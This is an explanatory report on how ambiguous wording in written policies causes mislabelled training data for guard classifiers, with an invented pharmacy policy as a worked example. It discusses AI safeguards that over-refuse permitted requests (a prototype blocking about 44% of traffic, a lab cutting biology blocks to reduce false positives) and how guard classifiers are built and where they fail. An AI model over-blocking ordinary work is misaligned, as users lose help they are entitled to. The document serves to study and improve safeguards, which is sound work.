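# How ambiguity in written policies becomes error in guard classifiers trained on synthetic data

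## How a written policy becomes a guard classifier

A guard classifier is a model that decides whether a message may pass into or out of an AI system. It runs alongside the main model, such as a customer-service chatbot, and checks the user's messages, the chatbot's replies before they are sent, or both. It labels each message "allow" or "block". Usually the classifier produces a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks messages that score above a threshold chosen by engineers. Most chatbots already have some safety training, but engineers can retrain or replace a separate guard without changing the chatbot.

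The rules come from a policy, a written statement of what the system may and may not do. The organisation that deploys the system, called the operator, writes it. At a large AI lab, safety researchers and subject experts may help. At a shop or a bank, the writer is more likely to be whoever runs the chatbot, perhaps with a lawyer reviewing the draft. Writing a good policy is hard in either place. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which accompanied a set of ready-made policies, says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise operational rules, and that this results in gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement and filtering that catches too much.

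Where the line falls has a large effect in practice. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the AI company Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on its top model by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Taken at face value, this means most of the earlier blocks were on requests Anthropic was willing to allow.

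### Policies in the weights and policies at run time

An operator can build a policy into a guard in two ways. The traditional way is to collect examples of allowed and forbidden messages, label them under the policy, and train a classifier on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that this classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the policy from what the examples with each label have in common. After training, the policy is stored in the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters), so changing it requires retraining the model.

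The alternative is a guard that reads the policy at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and returns a verdict. The developer can change the guard's behavior by editing the policy, without retraining it. But the reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes the same trade-off between "static" and "dynamic" guards.

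Ambiguous wording can cause errors in both kinds of classifier. It is a bigger problem when the policy is fixed, because the operator can't inspect the interpretation the model has learned, and rewording the policy has no effect until someone retrains the model.

### Why operators use synthetic data

Training a fixed-policy classifier requires many labelled examples. Paying people to find and label them is slow and expensive, and a policy change can make much of the work obsolete. Before launch, the system has no users and therefore no user messages to label.

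Operators also want a small, fast model because the guard has to check every message while the user waits. Small models tend to do badly when they are only given a policy and asked to apply it, and much better after training on the specific task. The operator therefore needs thousands of training examples before anyone has used the product.

To create synthetic training data, a large model reads the policy and writes examples, labels them, or does both. The operator supplies a page or two of text and gets back as many examples as the budget allows.

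### The pipeline, step by step

Anthropic has published the fullest account of the process in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes guards built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

They call the policy a constitution, and the published example, on chemical weapons, has two parts. The harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any "Schedule 1" chemical, along with ways around export and ordering controls. The harmless part is far longer. It includes common medications, the chemistry of cooking, high-school laboratory procedures and making a sandwich. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, because this guard is meant to catch only chemical weapons. Some of the terms are precisely defined. Schedule 1, for example, is a public list annexed to the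 Chemical Weapons Convention. But one permitted category is "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", and two careful chemists could easily disagree about what counts as "very basic".

A model then writes the examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, because an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of the harmful examples. They prompted it to write user queries in every category, and then both harmful and harmless answers to each query.

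As far as the published description goes, each query the model writes enters the training set labeled harmful or harmless according to the category it was written to illustrate. Sharma and colleagues describe no stage at which people check these labels one by one, though they withhold some details for security. They then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and by varying the surrounding instructions. These variants are meant to preserve the meaning of the original, so they keep its label.

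Filtering removes material that would harm training. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or wanders off topic, and a second, prompted model screens out the refusals. Sharma and colleagues also advise keeping "benign" queries from coming too close to the classification boundary, because those make the data noisy. In one of their systems, they left out a whole batch of automatically generated attack data because its benign examples looked too much like the harmful categories. This is sensible engineering, but it can leave the pipeline with the least data where the policy is hardest to apply.

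Anthropic supplemented the synthetic training data with harmless material collected from contractors, instead of using its customers' conversations.

Training itself is ordinary fine-tuning, that is, further training of an existing language model on the new examples. For the classifier that watches the chatbot's output, the quantity to minimise is

loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is the label of the whole text (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and pₜ is the classifier's estimated probability, after reading the first t tokens, that the whole text will be harmful. A token is a word or part of a word. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, regularises training by having the model continue to predict ordinary text. Because the classifier makes an estimate at every token, the system can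 cut off an answer partway through.

The constitution does not appear in this formula. The output classifier learns where the line falls from y and the choice of texts, though what the model learned in earlier training also has an influence. (The input classifier's prompt also includes a short summary of the task, but not the list of categories.) Sharma and colleagues got the best results by starting from a model with no safety training. They think the likely reason is that safety training gives a model its own notion of harm, for example that any talk of explosives is bad, which interferes with learning the finer distinctions in the constitution. They did not test this separately.

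For testing, the researchers chose thresholds that blocked as many attacks as possible while staying within fixed limits on false alarms, measured on public collections of chatbot prompts. The guarded system then blocked 95% of a held-out set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

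False alarms were much more common on questions close to the forbidden topic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to a small model's limited understanding of chemistry rather than to the wording of the constitution, and larger classifiers did generally make fewer of these mistakes.

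An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. To lower that rate, they expanded the harmless half of the constitution, recalibrated the thresholds and made the training data more varied. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced false alarms by finding topics that a classifier wrongly refused, adding them as harmless categories and training again. Developers can therefore use real traffic to correct a policy, provided that somebody recognises the classifier's errors.

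Anthropic's second version mainly changed the architecture. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer in the context of the question. In front of it they put a linear probe, which needs very little compute because it reuses the guarded model's internal activations, and which passes only suspicious exchanges (about 5.5% of traffic) to the full classifier. The refusal rate on a month of production traffic fell to 0.05%. The system now adds roughly 1% to compute, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The training data still comes from a constitution by the same method. Cunningham and colleagues list synthetic data aimed at teaching classifiers "the intended decision boundary" as a possible improvement, which suggests that they don't regard that part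 as solved.

### A small guardrail built before launch

Few operators have Anthropic's resources, but the method also works on a small scale. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency on a guard to catch off-topic requests, such as a user asking a healthcare-policy chatbot to write Python code. The team had no user data because the applications had not launched.

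Chua and colleagues began by describing the problem and its edge cases in words. OpenAI's GPT-4o used that description to generate more than two million pairs, each containing a system prompt (the developer's instructions to a chatbot) and a user message. It wrote the on-topic and off-topic messages for a given system prompt in a single generation. The team then fine-tuned two small models on the pairs. The better one reached an F1 score of 0.99 (1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms) on held-out synthetic data, and it needs about 0.03 seconds per pair. Scores stayed high on test data from other companies' models. The agency has used the guard internally since September 2024.

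This guard reads each application's system prompt at run time, so one model can serve many chatbots, but what it counts as "off-topic" is learned in training and stays fixed. The definition was that a message is off-topic if it is not relevant to the system prompt. That leaves open whether, for example, a question about parking at the clinic is off-topic for a healthcare-policy chatbot. GPT-4o had to make this kind of judgment two million times. Chua and colleagues warn that the classifier may inherit biases from the model that generated its data, and that relevance is harder to judge when the system prompt is broad.

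### Synthetic text and synthetic labels

"Synthetic data" can mean that a model wrote the text, assigned the labels, or both. Mazza and Levi, for example, had a model write some of their test cases and a person verify every label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight guard on Anthropic's pattern, goes partway in the other direction. Its labels follow from a written constitution, but its text is modelled on real prompts to avoid the tidy, uniform style of model-written ones. Its developers fixed the constitution, which has 46 files and 2,940 subcategories, before generating about 1.26 million records from it.

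Realistic text makes a classifier more reliable on the way people actually write, but it doesn't correct labels that rest on a misunderstanding of the policy. Having another model redo the labels may not help either. Cunningham and colleagues replaced their probe's original training labels with scores from a larger classifier and saw similar performance, but that classifier was itself built using the constitutional method.

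### A pharmacy chatbot

Suppose that a pharmacy chain is about to launch a chatbot and wants a guard for it. The policy, which is invented but not unusually bad, reads:

> The assistant must not give health advice or recommend products that could harm children unless they ask for it. It should always help customers use what they bought safely.

A customer writes: "I bought your cough syrup this morning. Can I take it together with the ibuprofen I have at home?"

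One sensible reader, perhaps worried about liability, would block this. Whether two medicines mix is health advice, which the policy forbids, and "unless they ask for it" applies only to products. This reader takes the policy's second sentence to be about storage, child-proof caps and the instructions on the box. Another sensible reader would allow the question because the customer did ask, and it is about using a purchase safely, which the assistant should always help with. The policy is ambiguous in other places too, such as who "they" refers to.

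Each of these two people has a *reading* of the policy, an interpretation precise enough to label every example. The *intended reading*, if there is one, is the one the operator would endorse on reflection. Shown the cough-syrup message, the pharmacy's manager might immediately say that the chatbot should help, or that it should send the customer to a pharmacist. The manager might also never have thought about it, in which case there is not yet a right answer for a classifier to learn.

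The message is a *contested case*, an example that gets different labels under different reasonable readings of the same policy. Most messages get the same label under both readings. For example, "When do you close?" passes under both, and a chatbot reply telling that customer, unprompted, to stop taking blood-pressure tablets would be blocked under both.

Models can also disagree about contested cases. Mazza and Levi had two model judges decide whether a factual explanation of what an adjuvant does in a flu vaccine counts as "health advice". One took a lenient view of borderline cases and labelled it as advice. The other did not, because the explanation recommended nothing. They agreed that it was not advice only after a second round of debate.

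If the pharmacy trained its guard on real messages labeled by its own staff, somebody would probably come across the cough-syrup question and have to decide, or at least ask the manager. When the policy is the only source of training data, that may never happen. A model either writes and labels examples of the question or writes none, leaving the classifier to extrapolate. Either way, the guard will allow or block the customer's message after launch. What determines whether it allows or blocks the message, and could the pharmacy have found out beforehand?

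## Types of ambiguity and the labelling error each one causes

Programmers had the pharmacy's problem long before anyone trained a guard classifier. When two programmers read a sentence in a written specification differently, they write programs that behave differently. Researchers in requirements engineering, the study of how to specify software, have therefore collected and named the ways a sentence can be ambiguous. They made these lists to help people write clearer documents, but the lists also help predict which messages a labeller will get wrong, because a misread "unless" causes different labelling errors from a vague phrase such as "health advice".

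### The types

Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, wrote a handbook for people who draft either kind of document. They take four classes of ambiguity from linguistics:

- Lexical ambiguity: a word has several meanings, like "bank".
- Syntactic ambiguity: a reader can group the words in more than one way. In "The police shot the rioters with guns", either side may have had the guns.
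- Semantic ambiguity: the words and the grammar are clear, but the sentence still has more than one logical form. "All linguists prefer a theory" could mean that they share a favourite or that each has their own.
- Pragmatic ambiguity: the meaning depends on context. Often the trouble is a pronoun, as in "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze".

Context includes what the reader already knows. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) gives the example of a system that must provide "real-time" statistics on a server. A system administrator might expect updates every minute, a software engineer might expect millisecond precision, and a manager would be happy with hourly or even daily figures.

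Berry and colleagues add vagueness and language error. A vague word has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because measuring a man of 1.8 metres more carefully won't settle whether he is tall. The handbook separates vagueness from generality. "Cousin" is general because it covers both men and women, but it leaves no real doubt about who is a cousin. A language error is a writer's mistake that makes the meaning unclear. For example, "Every light has their switch" might describe one switch or many.

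Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, use six types of ambiguity, which they chose for engineers whose software has to comply with the law. The types are lexical, syntactic and semantic ambiguity, vagueness, unclear references and incompleteness. An incomplete sentence is grammatical but gives too little detail to act on, like a pasta recipe that lists flour, eggs and salt without quantities.

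### Whether vague and incomplete rules count

Massey and colleagues count both vagueness and incompleteness as types of ambiguity. Under a standard from the engineering body IEEE, a specification is unambiguous only if every requirement in it has a single interpretation. They argue that vague and incomplete statements are ambiguous because such statements don't have a single, clear interpretation.

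Linguists tend to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity, because they regard a vague word as having one broad meaning. Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues also separate the two in *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*. On their account, an ambiguous sentence has several distinct, well-defined meanings, and the reader has to pick one. A vague sentence has one fuzzy meaning, and the programs that might satisfy it form a continuous range. The paper uses "absence" for missing information that the programmer has to get from somewhere else. Berry and colleagues, who remark that "ambiguity is ambiguous", take an intermediate position. Their handbook covers vagueness but leaves out problems caused by missing information.

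Researchers also disagree about where the border between syntax and semantics lies. Berry and colleagues classify unclear scope as semantic and put unclear pronouns on the border between semantics and pragmatics. Gervasi and colleagues call both syntactic, arguing that they would disappear if English used brackets to mark scope and numbers to show what each pronoun refers to.

The argument about vagueness matters to an operator, though most of the rest matters little. The broad definition is better for deciding what to look for in a policy, because a vague phrase produces contested cases just as surely as a sentence with two meanings does. Gervasi and colleagues' distinction is better for predicting what the labels will look like.

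### What readers find in a real regulation

Massey and colleagues tried out their six types of ambiguity on volunteers from a graduate privacy course at the Georgia Institute of Technology in spring 2014. After a tutorial, 17 participants had 50 minutes to mark the ambiguities in 104 lines of a US regulation on electronic health records. Those lines listed what health record software must do before healthcare providers can claim federal incentive payments for using it.

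The participants found an average of 33.47 ambiguities each, or about one every three lines. Vagueness (9.8) and incompleteness (9.0) were the most common types. Together they made up more than half of the total, though some researchers wouldn't count either as ambiguity.

The six types covered 97.5% of the ambiguities participants found, and participants wrote "Other" less than once each on average. These figures overstate the support for the list, because participants had just learned the six types, and people given six labels will usually find one that more or less fits. The researchers also couldn't check whether participants had chosen the right label. They argue that there is no right label, since no expert can prove to a reader who finds a statement ambiguous that it is clear.

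The participants agreed only weakly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, they scored 0.316 for how many ambiguities of each type they found and 0.045 on the simpler question of whether a given paragraph was ambiguous. Their different backgrounds seem to have contributed. The nine self-described technologists reported 1.8 times as many incomplete statements as the eight policy analysts, while the analysts reported 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists.

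Participants found some good examples of ambiguity. The regulation required software to end a session after "a predetermined time of inactivity", and one participant saw that "time" could mean a time of day, which would require the software to log everyone out at closing time. Massey and colleagues had read the text many times without noticing this.

*A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up with 48 participants, found that people could consistently identify the words they considered ambiguous but couldn't agree on why those words belonged to one type or another. Both studies are small, and the 2014 one used students and a single legal text. Still, they suggest that it is more useful for an operator to ask what a labeller would have to add to a phrase to apply it than to argue over whether the phrase is vague or incomplete.

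### The pharmacy policy, phrase by phrase

The pharmacy's policy has examples of nearly every type:

> The assistant must not give health advice or recommend products that could harm children unless they ask for it. It should always help customers use what they bought safely.

"Unless they ask for it" might apply only to recommending products, or to giving health advice as well. Write A for "the exchange involves health advice", H for "it involves recommending a product that could harm children" and Q for "the customer asked". The two readings of the first sentence are then:

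narrow: block if A or (H and not Q)

wide: block if (A or H) and not Q

The two rules give different labels exactly when A and Q are both true, that is, for health advice that the customer asked for. People mostly get health advice from a chatbot by asking for it, so the choice of reading decides the label for nearly all the health advice the chatbot would give.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a very similar problem in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). The law at issue let a defendant escape a mandatory minimum sentence only if, in simplified form, the defendant "does not have A, B, and C", where the letters stand for three features of a criminal record. The government argued that having any one of the three ruled a defendant out. Mark Pulsifer, who faced at least 15 years, argued that only the combination of all three did. Both readings were grammatically possible, and the appeals courts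 had split four to three. The Supreme Court sided with the government by six votes to three. It relied on context, pointing out that one of the three conditions would have had no effect under Pulsifer's reading. Every defendant with one or two of the features met the requirement under Pulsifer's reading but failed it under the government's.

The word "they" is also ambiguous. The plural nouns before it are "products" and "children", and customers aren't mentioned until the next sentence. Products can't ask for things, so by grammar alone the exception applies when children ask. The guard would then block a recommendation of adult-strength painkillers to a parent who had asked for one, and allow the same recommendation to a ten-year-old who had asked. Most people would reject this reading at once, based on what they assume a pharmacy wants, but the policy doesn't state its purpose.

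The first sentence has four readings because "unless" can have two scopes and "they" can have two referents. It allows the cough-syrup question only if "unless" covers health advice and "they" means customers.

The word "it" is weak evidence for the wide reading. "Products" is plural, so under strict grammar "it" refers to the health advice. But people often write "it" when they mean "them", and "it" could also refer loosely to a recommendation. Berry and colleagues describe this difficulty under language error. The reader doesn't know how careful the writer was, and so doesn't know how far to rely on the grammar.

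Choosing the wrong meaning of a word may do very little harm. For example, "children" can mean young people or somebody's sons and daughters of any age. The philosopher Scott Soames (2010) uses the second sense in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, where he recalls telling a benefits officer that he had two children, both over 21. For the pharmacy, the choice between the two senses matters only when a product might harm a grown-up son or daughter, and few messages can involve that.

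The phrase "harm children" is ambiguous in a subtler way. A peanut snack could harm some children but is harmless to most. The snack is covered if the phrase includes any product that could harm at least one child, but not if it includes only products that are dangerous to children in general. This ambiguity is semantic, because the words and grammar are all clear.

"Health advice" is vague because some messages, like the vaccine explanation that divided Mazza and Levi's judges, are neither clear cases nor clear non-cases. Suppose that every message x has a score s(x) for how strongly it counts as health advice, and that the operator would set the threshold at t* but the labeller sets it at t. The labeller then mislabels every message with a score between t and t*, always in the same direction, and labels the rest correctly.

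A single score is a simplification. Soames points out that whether a word like "neglect" applies depends on many things, and that strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. "Health advice" is similar, because messages vary in how personal they are, how specifically they say what to do, and whether they concern a prescription drug or a hot-water bottle. Two labellers who weigh these features differently will disagree about which messages are closer to the line, as well as about where the line is. The errors are still mostly borderline cases, but they may include both false positives and false negatives.

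Vague words can also cause very large errors. A labeller who reads "could harm" literally might set the threshold so low that nearly everything in the shop counts, even shampoo, because a child could come to harm with it.

The pharmacy's policy gives no age limit for "children". In Soames's anecdote, the officer told him that "over 21" was too vague, because the insurance sometimes covered employees' children up to their 26th birthday. Soames notes that his answer wasn't fuzzy but lacked the information she needed. The pharmacy's policy has both problems, since the word "children" has no precise boundary even before the missing age limit is considered. A generator writing an example about a 15-year-old therefore has to get a limit from somewhere else, and might take 18 from the law or 12 from the dosing instructions on a medicine box.

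Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill such gaps. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), left some of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the model met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases it did so more than 98% of the time. Models were much better at guessing format requirements (70.7%) than conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather, and most rules in a guard's policy are conditional.

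The defaults weren't stable either. When a model was updated, large drops in performance were almost twice as common on unstated requirements as on stated ones. The exact figures are probably out of date, because the models were from 2024 and early 2025 and the stronger ones guessed better. Yang and colleagues studied models carrying out tasks, which isn't quite the same as labelling. But if the pattern carries over, a pharmacy that regenerates its training data with a newer model could get a different age limit without changing its policy.

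Finally, the two sentences can conflict. Conflict isn't strictly a form of ambiguity, and neither list of types includes it, but it leaves a labeller in the same position. On the narrow reading, both the ban on health advice and the duty to help customers use their purchases safely apply to the cough-syrup question. Soames observes that most legal conflicts are like this, where two laws don't contradict each other outright but clash when somebody does something that falls under both. More rules create more of these overlaps, and a drafter can't foresee them all.

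A labeller that applies the first matching rule blocks the question, while one that gives priority to the word "always" allows it. In a pipeline like Anthropic's, where each example's label follows from its category, the same question could enter the training data twice, blocked as health advice and allowed as safe use.

The types also interact. The conflict over the cough syrup exists only on the narrow reading of "unless", because on the wide reading the ban doesn't cover advice that customers request. Readers who assume the pharmacy didn't mean to contradict itself could therefore resolve the conflict in two ways, which lead to opposite labels. One reader can take "unless" widely and allow the question, while a more cautious reader can take the second sentence narrowly and block it.

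### From type to error

The table lists the error each type should cause when the labeller's choice differs from the operator's. These are inferences from applying the definitions to an invented policy, not experimental findings about guard classifiers.

| Type | In the pharmacy policy | What the labeller has to supply | Which labels go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "children": young people, or sons and daughters | a meaning | all messages that fit only one of the meanings |
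| Syntactic | how far "unless" reaches | a grouping of the words | all health advice that customers request |
| Referential | "they": customers or children | a referent | all requests from adults that the exception should cover |
| Semantic | "harm children": any child, or children in general | a logical form | all products dangerous only to some children |
| Vagueness | "health advice", "could harm" | a cut-off | messages between the labeller's cut-off and the operator's |
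| Incompleteness | no age limit | a missing fact | whatever depends on that fact, following the generator's default |
| Conflict | the ban on advice and the duty to help | an order of priority | messages covered by both rules, depending on which one the labeller applies first |

In the lexical, syntactic, referential and semantic rows, the labeller chooses between separate readings, and a wrong choice flips the labels on a whole group of messages. That group can include messages that nobody would call borderline. If the labeller reads "unless" narrowly, for example, a request for health advice is as clear a case for blocking as any other. An operator who checks only difficult-looking examples could therefore miss the error entirely, though those examples are the right ones to check for errors caused by vagueness.

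The type of ambiguity doesn't determine the size of the error. In this policy, the syntactic ambiguity affects most of the health advice and the lexical ambiguity affects hardly anything, but in another policy the reverse could easily be true.

The table also assumes that the labeller applies one reading consistently. A model that switched between readings would produce mixed labels, which would at least reveal a problem. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on this from programming. Models wrote code from task descriptions with missing information, and on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically. If labelling is similar, a gap in a policy will often produce consistent labels that don't reveal it.

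### Vague on purpose

A good policy can contain vague words. Lawmakers, who have a lot of practice writing rules, use them deliberately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* compares speed limits, which are precise, with rules against careless driving, which countries also need because people drive badly in too many ways for any single measurement to cover. Many laws use "reasonable" for a similar purpose. Massey and colleagues mention that lawyers might require "reasonable" encryption, since a named standard could be out of date within a few years.

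Soames discusses a British law of 1933 against neglecting children, an example he takes from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. The law precisely defines a child or young person as someone under sixteen, but it doesn't define neglect, so it gives little help to a parent who wants to know whether a thirteen-year-old may babysit. Soames thinks the vagueness is worth this drawback. Whether a child is neglected depends on food, safety, medical care, schooling and many other things, and no checklist would correctly pick out even the clear cases. The vague word leaves the decision to social workers and courts, who can find out about the particular family.

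He adds that vague rules can make people more careful. If a college orders every department to cut its budget by 10%, it will get 10%. If it demands the largest cuts possible and threatens the graduate programmes of departments that hold back, some will cut more. This advantage doesn't transfer well to a guard, because a guard that errs on the side of caution blocks messages that the operator wanted to allow.

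The benefits credited to vagueness may come from generality instead. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, rejects the philosopher Roy Sorensen's claim that vagueness has no function in law, but agrees that most arguments for its value work only if one confuses it with generality. Soames similarly concedes that "neglect" is useful partly because it is so broad. This seems right for guard policies too. The pharmacy needs a broad term like "health advice" because customers will ask things that nobody thought of, but it doesn't need the borderline cases that come with the term. The manager could settle many of them in advance and still keep the term.

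Lawmakers can use vague words because somebody will interpret them later. In 1951 an English appeal court had to decide whether a chicken coop was a "vehicle". A man had put iron wheels on the coop and pulled it along a road behind his tractor, and the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates had acquitted him, but the appeal court decided that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of this law, which existed partly to protect road surfaces from damage by wheels like these. The judges had an actual coop to consider, they gave reasons, and they were correcting another court. Their decision could also guide later cases. Soames argues that when courts settle a borderline case, they change the content of the law by making it more precise than the legislature left it.

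*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts legal systems, which deal openly with ambiguity when drafting and applying rules, with current pipelines for aligning AI systems to written rules, which have no mechanism for doing so at either stage.

In a synthetic-data pipeline, the generator and labeller interpret the policy by making up thousands of cases and deciding them. Unless the operator builds in a review, nobody asks for the reasons behind those decisions or hears an appeal. A guard that reads the policy at run time is a little closer to a judge, since it has a real message to classify. Soames's case for leaving decisions to an interpreter depends on the interpreter knowing more about the facts than the people who wrote the rule. A generator working from two sentences has far less information about the pharmacy than the manager does. If the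 manager adds a rule that the chatbot may give "reasonable" safety information, the generator's output will determine what counts as reasonable, and the manager may never learn that the word needed interpreting.

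## How readers settle on one meaning without noticing

People often interpret an ambiguous sentence without realising that it has another meaning. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents*, gives the example "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." Many readers would take this to mean that the filter marks spam and leaves other mail alone. Taken strictly, it means that the filter does nothing to spam except mark it, so it must not delete any. A programmer who assumed the first meaning could add automatic deletion and see no conflict with the specification.

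Berry calls this subconscious disambiguation, and other researchers call it unconscious disambiguation. A reader who sees only one meaning has no reason to ask the writer whether another was intended. The writer may not have noticed the second meaning either. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can therefore disagree about a requirement without being aware of it. The pharmacy's manager and its labeller could disagree about "unless they ask for it" in this way, since each might find the sentence clear.

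### An experiment with a toy

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages* (2001), Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues measured how often readers settle on one meaning without noticing. They gave small teams of students from the University of Kaiserslautern and the Technical University of Munich a nine-page document about the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet. Each team used a different specification language to turn the document into a formal model, a description precise enough for a computer to simulate, and spent at least 100 hours on the task. The paper gives two figures for the total number of students, 17 and 19.

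The document had 57 known defects: 38 ambiguities, 13 incomplete statements and 6 conflicts. The researchers told the teams to report every defect they found to the document's author, who played the customer and answered their questions. At the end, the researchers went through the list with each team to find out what had happened to each defect.

The average Kaiserslautern team reported 39% of the incomplete statements but only 14% of the ambiguities. Without asking anyone, the teams settled 57% of the ambiguities correctly and 20% wrongly, compared with 16% and 4% of the incomplete statements. These last four figures leave out one team, which admitted to reporting only the problems it couldn't solve itself. The final interviews showed that the teams often hadn't noticed the ambiguities.

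When these students chose a meaning without asking, they were right about three times in four. People rarely notice themselves choosing a meaning, perhaps because they usually choose correctly.

The Munich teams did worse, settling 55% of the ambiguities correctly and misreading 37%, almost twice the share at Kaiserslautern. They worked without a customer because different university holidays left them no time to send in reports and wait for answers, so some may have noticed an ambiguity but had nobody to ask. The paper calls the difference between the sites significant, but it compares only three teams at each, and with so few teams even a complete separation between the sites would arise by chance one time in ten.

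No ambiguity was too hard for a team to resolve alone. Whenever a Kaiserslautern team reported an ambiguity and resolved it with the customer's help, at least one Munich team resolved it without help. One team could understand a sentence without trouble while another misread it and a third asked about it.

Kamsties and colleagues had expected the difference between ambiguous and incomplete statements. Missing information tends to leave a visible gap in a formal model, and software tools can detect some of these gaps. An ambiguous sentence leaves no gap, because whoever formalises it has to give it one precise meaning. If they choose the wrong meaning, the model will be clear but incorrect. Customers might recognise the mistake, but they are reluctant to read formal notation. Simulating the model can expose misreadings but can't prove that there are none. The researchers therefore recommend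 inspecting the original text for ambiguity before formalising it, and involving the customer during the work instead of afterwards.

Labelling has a stronger version of the same effect as formalising, because a label has only two values. Once the cough-syrup question is labelled "block", nothing in the training set shows that the labeller could reasonably have allowed it.

### A failed project with an unclear specification

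The best evidence that ambiguity matters less than all this suggests comes from a failed software project. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (De Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examines a data-processing system it calls Project X. About 80 people worked on it for a total of well over 40,000 hours, although the original estimate was 10,000. The project was cancelled in May 2009, after an independent test team had found more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

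The requirements were ambiguous. De Bruijn and Dekkers sampled 102 of the 279 and gave them to three professionals who knew nothing about the project. Each wrote down the interpretation that seemed to fit best, and then they compared their answers. They had interpreted 66 of the requirements in more than one way, including 25 that all three had understood differently. Separately, two reviewers checked the same sample against a checklist based on Berry and colleagues' handbook and found ambiguity in about 80% of it. Vagueness was the most common type, affecting 58 requirements. Language errors affected 32, and the problems of scope and grouping that "unless" causes in the pharmacy's policy affected around ten each.

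De Bruijn and Dekkers then traced the causes of 40 serious issues, including five they had picked because ambiguity seemed a probable cause. They attributed an issue to ambiguity only if the software met the requirement under one valid interpretation, the testers rejected it under another, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. They excluded issues where the testers objected only to a design choice that the specification left to the contractor.

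Only one of the 40 issues met these conditions. The specification said that batch jobs should finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the contractor never found out what the testers would accept as reasonable. Improving the speed took about 550 hours, or 2% of the budget overrun. The contractor accepted that the software was at fault in 27 of the other issues.

The contractor had known from the start that the requirements were unclear. It spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer to clarify them, and wrote an elaborate design. De Bruijn and Dekkers think that a document that looks bad prompts people to work out what it means. They suspect that ambiguity would do more harm in a document that looks good, because developers would be less inclined to question it.

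Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, examined another project and also found little damage. Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, objected that both studies had used small random samples, which could easily miss the rare ambiguity that causes a serious defect. They searched three other specifications for the types of ambiguity that people are least likely to know about and therefore least likely to discuss. Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (2016), reports an average of one such ambiguity for every 15 pages. The chief engineer of each project reviewed those that seemed most dangerous, and none had caused expensive damage. The engineers on each project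 all seemed to have chosen the same meaning without noticing that there was another.

These studies suggest that not every vague word in a policy is cause for alarm. Settling on one meaning without noticing does no harm if everyone involved reads the word the same way and that meaning is the one the customer wanted.

But the figure of one issue in 40 depends on a narrow definition of ambiguity. Five of the other issues concerned something that no requirement covered. When de Bruijn and Dekkers rechecked 13 of the 27 issues that the contractor had accepted as its own mistakes, they found no requirement behind nine of those either. Some of these nine were probably suggestions from the testers. Still, if incompleteness counts as ambiguity, gaps in the text may have contributed to 14 of the 40 issues. The method also couldn't detect requirements that developers and testers had misunderstood in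 the same way, because nobody would have filed an issue.

### What the pipeline is missing

Project X's developers knew that the text was unclear, and they could ask the customer about it. A synthetic-data pipeline normally has neither advantage.

The pharmacy's policy is two fluent sentences that look finished, which makes it the more dangerous kind of document if de Bruijn and Dekkers are right. The generator receives the policy with an instruction to write examples, and the published descriptions of the pipelines covered earlier mention no step for sending the operator a question. The Munich teams were in the same position, except that they went through their models with the researchers at the end.

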